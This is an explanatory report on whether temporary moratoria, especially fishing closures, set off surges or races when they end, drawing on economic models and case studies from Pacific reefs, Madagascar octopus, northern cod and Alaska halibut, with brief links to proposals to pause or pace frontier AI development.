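# Do temporary moratoria set off races when they end?

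## What is a temporary moratorium, and why might its end start a race?

A temporary moratorium is a ban on using or developing something for a period, after which the activity may resume. The word comes from the law of debt, where it means a postponement of payment. Governments have since imposed moratoria on hunting whales, mining in Antarctica and fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean, and some researchers now propose one on making artificial intelligence more powerful.

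Supporters usually justify such a ban by what happens while it lasts: fish breed, scientists study the risks, and officials write rules. When it ends, the people who want to fish, drill or build are still there, what they want may have become more valuable, and they may all start at once. Such a rush could undo some of what the ban achieved. Fisheries offer the best evidence on whether this happens, because officials have closed and reopened fishing grounds for decades and have counted the boats, the days fished and the catch.

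### Ending on a date or on a condition

In *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?*, Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron (2025) describe a moratorium in international law as a measure that postpones, suspends or rejects an activity. Would-be miners or whalers generally keep any existing rights and claims during a moratorium, but may not act on them until it ends.

A fixed-term moratorium ends on a set date. In 2000, the United States and Mexico agreed not to exploit the oil and gas straddling their seabed boundary in the Gulf of Mexico for ten years. A conditional moratorium ends when stated conditions are met. In *Protection of deep-ocean ecosystems and biodiversity through a moratorium on seabed mining*, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) called on states to prevent deep-seabed mining "unless and until" people comprehensively understand the risks and can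 ensure effective protection of the marine environment, among other conditions. Some moratoria combine the two types. Nine countries and the European Union closed the Central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing for 16 years, until 2037. The closure then renews for five years at a time unless a country objects or the parties adopt science-based fishing limits (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2017, *Pew Applauds International Agreement to Protect Central Arctic Ocean Ecosystem*).

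The way a moratorium ends probably affects what follows. If it ends on a known date, all competitors can buy equipment in advance and start at the same time. If it ends when a condition is met, they can't be sure of the date, and they may disagree about whether the condition has been met. Singh and colleagues point out that states want to hold off seabed mining for different reasons, including gaps in the science and the lack of a scheme for sharing profits, and that their coalition could break up once some of those gaps close. Some states would then regard the moratorium as over while others still observed it, and the first to leave would have no competition. What Singh and colleagues call a precautionary pause has no formal test for ending, so members could lift it as soon as they all wanted to. This form, the easiest to end, was by far the most popular. By August 2024, 25 states had called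 for a precautionary pause on seabed mining, six for a moratorium with explicit terms, and only France for an outright ban.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. Capability research is the work that makes models stronger, including training runs and the experiments behind them, while inference is running a trained model, for customers or inside the company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure in which a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. An AI pause temporarily halts increases in frontier capability. Pacing limits how fast capability grows without halting it, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines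 it as moderating when AIs above a specified level appear in a given jurisdiction. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing and says that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Opinion on a full pause is more divided. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume it in a worse position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees, and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, seeking a deal with China, and resuming slowly only if the talks fail.

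### Surge, race and destabilizing race

People who warn about the end of a ban often conflate outcomes that need different evidence and different remedies. In a surge, activity rises above its pre-ban level after the ban ends. If a fleet landed 500 tonnes a year before a closure, landing 800 tonnes a year afterwards is a surge, while returning to 500 is only a resumption. In a race, competitors speed up because what each gets depends on being early. A race is destabilizing when it raises a danger that everyone shares or breaks down the rules meant to limit that danger.

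A surge and a race can each occur without the other. Suppose the stock has doubled during the closure and each boat has its own allotment. The fleet may land 800 tonnes at leisure over the whole year, which is a surge without a race. Or suppose officials reopen the ground with a limit of 400 tonnes, and boats that used to fish all year now catch the full amount in two weeks. Annual landings would fall, so anyone who looked only at the annual figures would miss the race.

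Detecting a surge requires comparing activity after the ban with activity before it. The last year before the ban may be a misleading baseline, since people may hurry to fish or build before it starts. But a rise above the earlier level does not show that the ban caused it. If landings had been growing by 10 percent a year before a three-year closure, the same growth would have taken them from 500 tonnes to about 665 without the ban. A fleet that lands 600 tonnes when it returns has surged above its old level but is still below the level expected without a ban. Where an activity has never taken place, as with fishing in the Central Arctic, there is no earlier level, so later activity can only be compared with what would likely have happened without the ban.

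Nobody can observe that path, so researchers have to estimate it from similar places that had no ban. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith used this kind of design for a different question in *Slowing the race to fish*. They matched 39 US fisheries where managers had introduced catch shares, which are rights to a set part of the permitted catch, with control fisheries. Few moratoria allow such a close comparison. There is one Antarctica and one worldwide ban on commercial whaling, and a comparison with another continent or animal would not persuade many people.

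Evidence of a race in a fishery would include how long the season lasts, what share of the catch boats land in its first days, and how much owners spend on speed. The decisive comparison is with the same activity under a rule that doesn't reward coming first. If boats hurry just as much when each has a guaranteed tonnage, something else is driving them, perhaps the weather or a holiday market, and they are not racing in the sense used here.

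Whether a race is destabilizing depends on who bears the harm. Birkenbach and colleagues list five effects of the race to fish: owners overspend on vessels and engines, the market gluts, crews take more risks at sea, boats kill more fish they did not mean to catch, and regulators lose control of the total catch. Overspending and gluts are wasteful but can leave the stock healthy. But a fleet that exceeds the catch limit before officials can close the season endangers the fish everyone depends on. Comparing the actual catch with the limit shows whether this has happened. Danger to crews falls somewhere in between, because each crew runs its own risk but can't avoid it by staying in port through a storm without giving up fish to the others.

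### Why open water fills up with boats

In 1951 the economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, Canada. He found several fisheries, above all lobster, where landings had not risen in years although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces how he turned this observation into a theory. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at what the average boat catches, because he will catch roughly the same. He ignores that part of his catch would otherwise have gone to the boats already there. So people keep joining until the average boat only just covers its costs, well past the point where one more boat adds fish worth less than it costs to run.

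Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, put this into equations. The fish population P shrinks as the catch L grows (P = a − bL). The catch depends on fishing effort E and the fish population (L = cEP). Cost rises in proportion to effort (C = qE), and the fishermen keep R = L − C, with the catch measured in money. Solving the first two equations gives a catch of acE / (1 + bcE), so each added unit of effort brings in less than the one before. A sole owner would stop where R is largest, at an effort of (√(ac/q) − 1) / bc. Under open access, where anyone may fish, effort grows until R is zero, at (ac/q − 1) / bc. The second effort is 1 + √(ac/q) times the first, so in this model open access always draws more than twice the most profitable effort if fishing can make a profit at all (ac > q).

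Suppose a fishing boat costs $100,000 a season and would catch $400,000 worth of fish on an untouched stock. Suppose also that twenty boats are enough to halve the catch per boat. With twenty boats, each lands $200,000 worth of fish and the fleet makes a profit of $2 million, the most it can make. A twenty-first boat would add only about $98,000 to the total catch, less than it costs, yet its owner would take home about $195,000 worth of fish, because most of the difference would come from the other boats' catches. So the owner joins, and so do others, until sixty boats land $100,000 worth each and nobody makes a profit. The total catch is then 50% larger than it was with twenty boats, but the $2 million profit is gone. Gordon held that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, which is the surplus above the cost of fishing.

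This implies that the first boats back on a newly reopened ground do very well and that their success brings in others. Francis Christy, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, drew the same conclusion in *The Costs of Uncontrolled Access in Fisheries*. He argued that if all fishermen hold back together and returns rise later, the higher returns will draw in more fishermen until the average return falls to what it was before they held back.

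However, Gordon's theory gives good reason to expect an eventual surge in effort when an open fishery recovers, but it is little help in predicting a race on opening day. It compares resting points and gives no timetable, so the forty extra boats might arrive in the first week or over fifteen years. It also lacks a stock that recovers over time, which the biologist Milner Schaefer supplied three years later. Gordon also treats all boats as alike. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, an essay for the Iowa Law Review, argues that when people differ in skill and cost, the better ones find the best spots and go on earning a surplus even with open access. In such a fishery the newcomers are less able, and entry should stop sooner than the simple arithmetic implies.

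### Why a limit on the total leaves the race in place

The obvious remedy is a total allowable catch, a limit on how much of the stock all boats together may land in a season. It protects the fish if officials can enforce it, but it also creates a deadline, since other boats will take whatever one boat fails to catch before the limit is reached. Christy described how owners build bigger and faster boats, and more of them, to get the largest share before the season closes, and how the season gets shorter as they all do this. In the surf clam fishery off the US East Coast, managers trying to spread the catch over the year cut fishing to one day a week.

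Economists call this arrangement regulated open access: officials control the total but not who joins. The standard model comes from Homans and Wilen's *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use* (1997). Frances Homans had worked out its main parts four years earlier in a dissertation, *Modeling regulated open access resource use*. In the dissertation, regulators choose a target harvest that will keep the stock safe, then use the fleet's daily catching capacity to set a season long enough to land the target. Owners decide whether to join based on the season and the profits on offer. More boats mean a shorter season, and the stock, harvest, fleet size and season length are determined together.

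Homans fitted the model to the North Pacific halibut fishery, whose seasons had by then become very short, and compared its predictions with Gordon's. In the simulations, regulation increased the fish stock and the harvest, as intended, but this attracted a larger fleet than the fishery would have had without regulation. The result is relevant to moratoria because a closure that rebuilds a stock has the same effect as a cautious regulator, only more abruptly. The fleet can also swing back and forth afterwards, depending on how fast owners and officials adjust. Because the finding comes from simulations of one fishery, not a comparison of real fleets, it is better evidence of how such an effect can arise than of how large it usually is.

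*Towards a Theory of the Regulated Fishery* gives a model in which owners build too many boats without making a mistake. Each fisherman chooses how much capacity to own while anticipating what other fishermen and the regulators will do. In equilibrium, the fishery has too much capacity, and the regulators limit its use with short seasons and restrictions on gear.

### Ten boats and a thousand tonnes

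Suppose a fish stock has just reopened with a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes, and ten boats can each catch 10 tonnes a day. Together they land 100 tonnes a day, so the season lasts ten days and each boat ends up with 100 tonnes.

Now one owner doubles the boat's capacity to 20 tonnes a day. The fleet lands 110 tonnes a day and reaches the limit in just over nine days. That boat takes 182 tonnes, or 18 percent of the total instead of 10, and each of the others drops to 91 tonnes. If the other nine owners respond by doubling their capacity too, the fleet lands 200 tonnes a day and the season shrinks to five days. Each owner is then back at 100 tonnes but has a more expensive boat.

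| Rule and fleet | Length of season | Catch of a faster boat | Catch of an ordinary boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit, no boat doubles | 10 days | none in the fleet | 100 tonnes |
| Common limit, one boat doubles | 9.1 days | 182 tonnes | 91 tonnes |
| Common limit, all boats double | 5 days | 100 tonnes | none in the fleet |
| 100 tonnes for each boat, one doubles | 5 days for the faster boat, 10 for the rest | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

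An owner can't avoid this by holding back. Say fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and the bigger engine and hold cost $40,000 a season, net of any fuel that the shorter season saves. The first owner to double gains about 82 tonnes, worth $82,000. An owner who holds out while the other nine double is left with about 53 tonnes, and can regain 47, worth $47,000, by doubling too. Doubling is therefore profitable whatever the others do, so all ten owners double. Together they spend $400,000 a season to catch the same amount of fish as before.

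New boats shorten the season, just as faster ones do. Ben-Hasan, Walters and Sumaila (2019), in *Effects of Management on the Profitability of Seasonal Fisheries*, show that when a fleet is large enough to take all the available fish, the length of the season is inversely proportional to the number of boats, while the total catch stays the same. Under open access, boats keep joining until an owner earns no more than in some other line of work. Barring newcomers only partly helps. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) warns that licence limits do not reduce capacity by themselves, and that fishermen who face a restriction on one kind of equipment tend to add more of whatever the rules leave unrestricted, as the ten owners do with their bigger engines. This is known as capital stuffing.

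The last row of the table changes only the rule for dividing the catch, giving each boat its own 100 tonnes. An owner who doubles a boat's capacity lands the same 100 tonnes in five days instead of ten, and the other nine lose nothing by being slower. A faster boat might still be worth having if it saved wages or brought a better price for the fish, but it can no longer reduce the other boats' catch. Birkenbach and colleagues found that catch shares, which work this way, slow the race on average in US fisheries.

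### Three conditions for a race

The models and the arithmetic suggest three conditions under which the end of a ban should start a race: a prize that grew during the ban, capacity that stayed ready, and access decided by speed. These conditions are not equally important. In the ten-boat example, dividing the catch by speed is enough to start a race, even with a fixed limit and no newcomers. The size of the prize and the amount of ready capacity determine how many competitors turn up and how soon.

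A successful closure makes the prize larger, since its purpose is usually to let the stock recover. Suppose the reopened stock above could bear a catch of 2,000 tonnes instead of 1,000. The original ten boats would need twenty days to catch it, and each would land $200,000 worth of fish. If a boat costs $50,000 a season, including what its owner could have earned elsewhere, the fleet could grow to forty boats before profits reached zero, and the season would then last five days. In AI, the counterpart would be overhang, which is unused potential in chips or known methods that builds up during a pause. The prize would grow less if the stock recovered poorly, the catch limit on reopening were low, or buyers had switched to something else during the ban. The claim that a larger prize encourages a race would look doubtful if boats rushed just as hard onto grounds where the fish had not come back,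 or mostly ignored grounds where they had.

Besides the prospect of profit, a race on the first day also requires boats, crews and licences that owners have kept through the ban. Moratoria tend to help keep participants ready because they preserve existing claims. The companies now exploring the deep seabed hold 15-year contracts that the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining there, can extend by up to five years at a time. Singh and colleagues suggest that states could use such extensions to protect the companies' rights during a moratorium. That would be fair to the companies, but it would also keep them ready to mine when it ends. In a fishery, readiness declines over time as boats rust, crews retire and, by the reasoning of Ben-Hasan and colleagues, owners leave when they can earn more at something else. Government buyouts of boats speed this up. A ban long enough to empty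 the harbours would test how much local readiness matters. If a rush still followed, capacity must have moved in quickly from other waters, and local readiness would matter much less than it seems to.

The condition that rules can change most directly is that access goes to the fastest. It is fully met when everyone shares one catch limit and starts on the same day. Giving each boat its own share removes most of the reward for speed, and a lottery or a fixed order of entry would do the same for permits, provided people believe the authorities will stick to the allocation. Some reward for speed can remain, for example where the first boats to arrive get the best spots even though each boat's tonnage is safe. Fisheries that switched from a shared limit to individual shares provide the strongest test, because the fish, the boats and the market stay much the same while the reward for speed goes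 away. If seasons stayed as short after the switch, the explanation would be wrong.

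## What happens when closed fishing grounds reopen?

People in the Pacific islands have closed and reopened their reefs for centuries. A community or family with rights to a reef stops all fishing there, then lifts the ban when it needs food or money, perhaps for a wedding, school fees or a clinic. Researchers call these reefs periodically harvested closures, and Melanesia probably has more than a thousand of them. They are close to a repeated experiment on temporary moratoria, because each reef reopens many times while similar reefs nearby stay open to fishing.

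### Heavy fishing for a few days

*Fishing dynamics associated with periodically harvested marine closures* (Cohen, Cinner and Foale, 2013) examines four closures in Solomon Islands, the largest covering 0.63 square kilometres. Observers in six villages weighed catches day and night as people came ashore. They recorded 971 fishing trips, 239 of them to the reopened reefs. One reef opened for 12 days to raise money for a church, and the other three opened for the whole of December. While the reefs were open, average daily fishing effort per square kilometre was 4 to 60 times that on nearby reefs with no ban, and it was generally highest near the start of the opening.

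These multiples are uncertain. Fishing effort on small reefs varies so much from day to day that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four. Lifting a ban also does not always draw people. Another reef had only four trips all month, because people thought it a poor fishing ground and disagreed about who owned it.

The contrast disappears over a full year. Cohen and colleagues estimated that annual fishing effort in the closures was low to moderate compared with reefs that stayed open. Yet all four closures were closer to the villages than most of the comparable reefs, so without a ban they would probably have been among the most heavily fished. This looks like a burst of fishing in a year with less fishing overall, rather than a surge. But they had no data from before the closures began, so they could not confirm that yearly effort had fallen.

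It is also unclear whether the people on the reopened reefs were fishing more or had only moved from other reefs. Outsiders rarely came, and nearly all the boats were dugout canoes, so no fleet had arrived from elsewhere. If villagers had only switched reefs, effort on the open reefs should have dropped when the closures opened. Cohen and colleagues found no consistent drop, but they also found no significant rise in total effort across all fishing grounds. The closures made up at most 5 percent of the reef area that people fished, and a shift that small is easily hidden by daily variation in effort.

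The same openings show how quickly the extra catch can run out. *Catch Rates, Composition and Fish Size from Reefs Managed with Periodically-Harvested Closures* (Cohen and Alexander, 2013) compared catch rates on the four closures with those on 55 open reefs. People gathering shellfish and other invertebrates by hand collected twice as much per hour on the closures as on the open reefs. On the largest closure they collected 2.17 kg an hour in the first week but only 0.80 kg an hour afterwards, compared with 1.03 kg on open reefs in the area. Effort there was highest on the first day, stayed high for 11 days and then dropped for the rest of the month. This roughly fits Gordon's theory, which predicts that people come while the average return is good and leave when it is not. However, the 0.80 kg figure is based on only nine trips, and people fishing with lines or spears did not have significantly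 higher catch rates on the closures.

A similar pattern appears in Honolulu, where the state opens a stretch of shore between Waikīkī and Diamond Head to fishing every other year. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Biennial no-fishing zone returns to Waikīkī-Diamond Head area in 2023* (2022), David Sakoda, a state fisheries manager, said fishing effort and catch are highest at the very beginning of the open years, taper off over the first month, and stay much lower for the rest of the year.

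### Fish that lose their fear of spearguns

Fish can become less wary during a closure, so a good catch on opening day need not mean that the stock has grown. Januchowski-Hartley, Cinner and Graham (2014), in *Fishery benefits from behavioural modification of fishes in periodically harvested fisheries closures*, measured how close a diver could get to a fish before it fled. They did this before and after a harvest in two periodic closures, and also in two permanent reserves and two areas open to fishing. Before the harvest, the fish that people hunt were less wary in the closures than in the fished areas. Afterwards, surgeonfish in the closures fled before a diver came within speargun range.

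People caught more for their effort in the closures than on ordinary trips. Their fish were generally larger, but not by enough to explain the difference. Surgeonfish were much more common in the catch from the closures, although the closures had held no greater weight of them than the fished areas. So at least part of the extra catch came from fish that were easier to spear. Goetze, Januchowski-Hartley and colleagues (2017), in *Fish wariness is a more sensitive indicator to changes in fishing pressure*, found that fish also became less wary in closures where villagers mainly drove them into nets, and that this was associated with more efficient harvests.

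A closure can therefore increase the catch available at reopening without adding any fish. The extra catch goes to whoever arrives before the fish become wary again, which gives people a reason to come early even where there is no catch limit. None of these studies tested whether people hurry for that reason. Still, managers should not take a large first-day catch as proof of recovery.

### Harvests that used up what the ban had built

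The best summary of what happens to the fish comes from Goetze, Claudet and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating multiple benefits from periodically harvested fisheries closures*. They searched 125 publications for fish counts made inside and outside a closure, before and after a harvest. Adding five unpublished surveys of their own from Fiji gave them ten usable closures. Before harvests, these held 92 percent more target fish by weight than reefs open to fishing. The harvests then removed 49 percent of that weight, which on average was almost exactly what the closure had added. If an open reef holds 100 kg of target fish, the closure would hold 192 kg before the harvest and 98 kg after it.

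Results varied widely around the average, and some of that variation bears on why people rush. Harvests removed a greater share of the fish by weight from larger closures and where fishing pressure outside was high. They also removed a greater share by number from reefs that had been closed longer. This fits the idea that people rush harder when there is more to catch. But longer closures also tended to have more harvest effort, and with ten cases Goetze and colleagues could only look at each factor separately.

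Catching all the fish a ban has added does no lasting harm if they recover before the next opening, but they often don't have time. The closures in the sample had lasted less than two years on average, and Goetze and colleagues recommend at least three years between harvests. In *Periodically harvested closures require full protection of vulnerable species*, researchers returned to five closures a year after a harvest. Only one closure showed a significant recovery benefit for species with low or moderate vulnerability to fishing, and none did for highly vulnerable species.

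In September 2008, villagers on Kia Island, Fiji, opened their closed fishing ground for a five-week fundraiser. Jupiter, Weeks and colleagues had counted fish there beforehand and found about 8,100 kg per hectare in the north of the closure, compared with about 600 kg in a nearby area open to fishing (*Effects of a single intensive harvest event on fish populations*, 2012). Four weeks into the harvest, the large fish that people most wanted were severely depleted. A year later, the total weight of fish in the closure was still lower than before the harvest. From this case, the Wildlife Conservation Society concluded that four weeks of intensive fishing can remove all the positive effects of protection.

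Fishing during the five weeks may not account for the whole loss. Several kinds of fish became more numerous in the open area during the harvest, which suggests that some fled there. Jupiter and colleagues also suspected that people kept fishing in the closure after the ban resumed. When a ban is hard to reinstate, fishing continues after the planned opening ends.

The longest record comes from state surveys of Waikīkī between 1978 and 2002, analysed in *Effects of rotational closure on coral reef fishes* (Williams, Walsh and colleagues, 2006). The weight of fish tended to rise during closures of one to two years, but it fell by more when fishing resumed, and over the whole period it dropped by about two-thirds. Fish longer than 40 cm from the main target groups almost disappeared. After the state permanently closed part of the area in 1988, the decline there reversed at first. An invasive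 seaweed later damaged the habitat, especially in the permanent reserve, yet the reserve still had nearly twice the weight of target fish. Sakoda remarked in 2022 that first-week catches had been shrinking, which suggests that fishers were also gaining less by arriving early.

Some rushes do less damage. New Caledonia closed the 25 km Aboré reef in 1988 and reopened two-thirds of it in August 1993 for a fishing experiment. In *Considering multiple-species attributes to understand better the effects of successive changes*, Preuss, Pelletier and colleagues (2009) report that observers saw 800 boats in the first two weeks and estimated the catch at 8.7 tons, both about as high as previous figures for an entire year. Divers counted fish just before the opening and again two years later, in both the opened part and the part that stayed closed.

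Preuss and colleagues detected no effect of the opening on the total number or weight of fish. Both declined over the period, but they also declined where fishing was still banned. Fishing did appear to harm fish-eating and wide-ranging species, which declined significantly in the opened part. The overall effect may have been mild partly because the reserve was large. It covered about 150 square kilometres, so the first two weeks' catch came to less than 100 kg per square kilometre of the opened part. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues used 5,000 kg per square kilometre of reef a year as an upper limit for sustainable fish catches. Three of their four closures stayed below it. The fourth, which covered only 0.04 square kilometres, exceeded it, mainly because people used nets and explosives on schools of small fish.

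### Can pulse harvests work?

*Optimized fishing through periodically harvested closures* (Carvalho, Jupiter and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to test whether short harvests between closures could do as well as ordinary fishing or a permanent ban. In the model, a fishing area has two parts, and managers can close one of them. Each year a fish population of size x grows to x + rx(1 − x/K), where r is the growth rate and K is the largest population the area can support. Fishers then catch a fraction 1 − e^(−qE) of the fish, where E is their effort and q is how easily the fish are caught. The remaining fish spread between the two parts.

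In this model, catchability (q) rises while an area is closed because the fish become less wary, whereas most models of this kind keep it fixed. Using measurements from 24 sites, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that a spearfisher can get within range of about 43 percent of fish after one year of closure, and a larger share after longer closures.

In the main example, managers can close 30 percent of the area. The best schedule keeps it closed for one or two years between single harvests. The catch and the stock are then as large as under the best alternative. The catch per unit of effort is 3 percent higher than with no closure and 9 percent higher than with a permanent one. These gains are small, and they disappear if the closure does not make the fish less wary.

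The model shows that pulse harvests can work, but it leaves out most of what could go wrong at a reopening, including a crowd on the first morning. It sets each year's effort to produce the largest sustainable catch, as if one manager controlled all the fishing. Each harvest in the model also lasts a year, whereas the five that Goetze and colleagues surveyed in Fiji lasted one to seven days.

Carvalho and colleagues tested the effects of overfishing. With effort 30 percent above the best level, periodic closures still gave a 5 percent higher catch per unit of effort than a permanent closure, but a 1 percent smaller catch and a 2 percent smaller stock. When effort was 55 percent or more above the best level, the permanent closure did better on all three measures. Carvalho and colleagues think this may explain why periodic closures succeed in some places and fail in others, such as Kia Island.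 In Dialogue Earth's *Temporary fishing bans can protect fish stocks, finds study*, some other fishery experts reject the approach altogether, arguing that only permanent bans properly protect wildlife and ecosystems.

### Octopus in Madagascar

Octopus grow fast and die young, so a closure of a few months can make a large difference. Villages in southwest Madagascar began trying such closures in 2004. *Lessons learnt from experimental temporary octopus fishing closures in south west Madagascar* (Benbow, Humber and colleagues, 2014) examined the first two years of catches. Octopus from the closures were 41 percent heavier or longer on average than those from comparison sites, and the total catch on opening days rose significantly. But so many people came to fish on the opening tide that those who caught anything took home no more weight than usual. Catches returned to their earlier level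 within days.

Fishers did better in the second round, when several closures opened at the same time. The weight of octopus per successful fisher rose significantly, presumably because the crowd had more places to go. Benbow and colleagues therefore warned against opening one site on its own. The octopus had grown in both rounds, so the difference in catches probably came from the crowding.

Longer records are more encouraging. *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures* (Oliver, Oleson and colleagues, 2015) analysed 36 closures over eight years, each lasting two to seven months and covering about a fifth of a village's fishing area. Landings from a closed site were 718 percent higher in the 30 days after it reopened than in the 30 before it closed. Mongabay's *Periodic closure of fishing grounds boosts octopuses and helps coastal communities* (2015) gives the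 averages as about 50 kg before and 405 kg after. On those figures, the extra 355 kg in the first month would make up for seven months without fishing at 50 kg a month. Oliver and colleagues also found that the benefits outweighed the catch villagers had given up.

This counts as a surge under the definition used here, at least for a month, and it was profitable. Catch per unit of effort rose too, so the surge did not come only from more people fishing. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the closures if villages tended to close sites when catches were already poor. Several of the researchers worked for Blue Ventures, a conservation organisation that supports the closures.

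Blue Ventures' *Sharing success temporary octopus fishery closures* reports that 5,359 people from 28 villages took part in 15 openings in one year. Together they caught a little over 10 tonnes, or about 2 kg each. The island of Andranombala let only its own residents fish at its opening, and its catch per unit of effort more than doubled. We would expect this if crowding, rather than a shortage of octopus, was limiting each person's catch. However, this is a single case with no comparison site, and the rule limited how many people could fish without giving each of them a fixed share.

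### Fleets and anglers that wait for a date

China imposes a much larger closure every summer. It began in the Yellow and East China Seas in 1995 and spread to the South China Sea in 1999. Since 2017 the ban has started on May 1 and lasted three and a half to four and a half months, depending on the area and the type of boat. Satellite tracking of large vessels shows that fishing drops sharply during the ban and rises again when it ends.

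Such a jump shows that boats obey the ban and return when it ends, but they may be fishing no harder than they did in April. Large autumn landings are not decisive either, because young fish have had the summer to grow. A more useful test would compare hours at sea per boat in autumn and spring, adjusted for weather and the usual seasonal movement of the fish. Without that comparison, the fleet's yearly return to sea is weak evidence that the ban increases fishing overall.

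The South Atlantic red snapper fishery, off the southeastern United States, has had very short seasons since it reopened. In January 2010, regulators banned catching the fish because the stock was badly depleted. In most years since 2012, they have allowed anglers a few days of fishing. The season lasted six days in 2018, three in 2021 and one in 2024. The stock was growing during those years, which made the fish easier to catch, so anglers reached the catch limit sooner, much as in Homans's model.

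But a short season does not always set off a race between boats. Officials announce the dates in advance, and each angler may keep only one red snapper a day, so a faster boat doesn't get anyone a bigger share. Instead, the short season crowds a year's worth of trips into a day or two, whatever the weather. Anglers still catch red snapper the rest of the year while fishing for other species, and many of the fish die after being thrown back, as the rules require. Far more fish die this way than anglers bring home, so most of the harm to the stock happens outside the open season.

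### Northern cod: two years that became 32

The northern cod moratorium off Newfoundland and southern Labrador shows that a temporary ban can last far beyond its planned end date. The catch peaked at around 800,000 tonnes in 1968, most of it taken by foreign trawlers, and by 1992 the stock had collapsed. On July 2 of that year, John Crosbie, Canada's fisheries minister, announced that the fishery would close for two years. About 30,000 people lost their work.

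The cod didn't recover in two years, or even in ten. The government still allowed a small inshore fishery from 1998, with a limit that never exceeded 9,000 tonnes a year. Catch rates fell, and the government closed the fishery again in 2003. So a reopening can fail because it comes too early, even if it is small and sets off no rush. Another small inshore fishery started in 2006. By 2023 its limit had grown to about 13,000 tonnes, although the moratorium was officially still in force.

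In June 2024 the government declared the moratorium over and set a total allowable catch of 18,000 tonnes, which it raised to 38,000 tonnes for 2025. The limit had almost tripled since 2023, but this was not a surge by the standards of the fishery before the ban. The 2025 limit was less than 5 percent of the 1968 catch and far below the limits of the years just before 1992.

The dispute over the reopening was partly about whether the cod had recovered at all. In 2023 government scientists revised their assessment method, using records that go back to the 1950s, and this lowered the threshold below which they classify the stock as critical. The cod moved out of the critical category mainly because the threshold had changed, and the stock's growth had stalled in the preceding years. Fisheries department officials advised against ending the moratorium, and conservation groups objected that the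 government was putting the recovery at risk. The government replied that the new catch limit was cautious. A conditional moratorium on seabed mining could end in a similar dispute.

The other quarrel was over who would get the fish. The government gave part of the 2024 catch to Canadian offshore trawlers, and ending the moratorium also entitled foreign fleets to a share outside Canadian waters. The inshore fishers' union objected strongly, because earlier governments had promised the first 115,000 tonnes to inshore and Indigenous fishers. These groups were competing for shares before the fishing began, and in that kind of competition political influence helps more than fast boats.

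None of the three conditions for a race was strong when the cod fishery reopened. The permitted catch was small, and after 32 years many crews had retired, moved away, or turned to crab and shrimp. In the small fishery before 2024, officials had also limited how much each inshore fisher could land in a week, which left little to gain by hurrying. The lack of a race therefore fits the explanation, but the case can't show which condition mattered most. A harder test would be a fishery that reopened to both inshore boats and trawlers with a much larger catch limit and no fixed shares.

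## What turned fishing seasons into derbies, and did catch shares end them?

By the early 1990s, boats off Alaska caught a whole year's Pacific halibut in a few days. Fishermen call such a season a derby. Boats compete for a shared catch limit until they reach it, then wait for the next opening. Each opening resembled the end of a ban, because the grounds had been closed for months, the permitted catch was large, and no boat had a fixed share. Halibut therefore offers the harder test that northern cod could not. But the long closures were a result of the racing, not its cause. Research on derbies covers how people divide access to a fishery that is already running, so it does not directly measure what happens when a ban expires.

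### A year's halibut in a few days

Commercial fishing for halibut off Alaska began on a small scale in the 1880s. In the 1920s, diesel engines and machinery for hauling long lines of hooks increased landings, and the stock declined. By the 1980s the fleet was much larger than the catch required. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, managers tried stricter rules, which made the race for fish worse. In the last seasons before individual quotas, boats landed the entire limit of about 43 million pounds (19,500 tonnes) within days.

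The haste caused problems at sea and on land. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, describe crowded grounds, lost gear and crews with a reason to neglect safety. Processing plants received a glut of hurriedly handled fish and froze most of it, which lowered the price. Officials struggled to manage such a short season while it was under way, and the fleet sometimes exceeded the catch limit.

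The fishery for sablefish, a second species that Alaska later put under the same quota programme, took years to become a derby. Foreign vessels caught most of the sablefish until Congress passed a fisheries law in 1976, and American boats then moved in. Between 1982 and 1988, the number of active vessels over 50 feet long grew tenfold, and the number of smaller ones grew 14-fold. The season shrank from nearly the whole year to a few weeks in some areas. The crowding that Gordon's theory predicts was slow to develop here, although the fishery was valuable and open to anyone with a licence.

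British Columbia gave its halibut boats individual quotas in 1991, while Alaska kept its derby until 1995, so for four years fishermen in neighbouring waters sold the same species under different rules. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues summarise earlier findings in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*. The share of the catch that Canadian wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42 to 94 percent, and the price that fishermen received rose by 22 to 34 percent. British Columbia's halibut had cost 15 percent more than Alaska's, and the gap grew to 70 percent. A general rise in demand would not easily explain the wider gap, since it should have raised both prices. But part of the premium may have depended on Alaska's derby, which kept fresh halibut scarce.

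The council that manages federal fisheries in Alaska chose individual quotas in December 1991, and they took effect in 1995. Large changes followed over the next two decades.

| Alaska's individual quotas | Halibut | Sablefish |
|---|---|---|
| Season just before quotas | a few days | a few weeks in some areas |
| Season under quotas | over 8 months | over 8 months |
| Fall in active boats by 2014 | 73% | 67% |
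| Fall in number of quota holders by 2014 | 44% | 21% |

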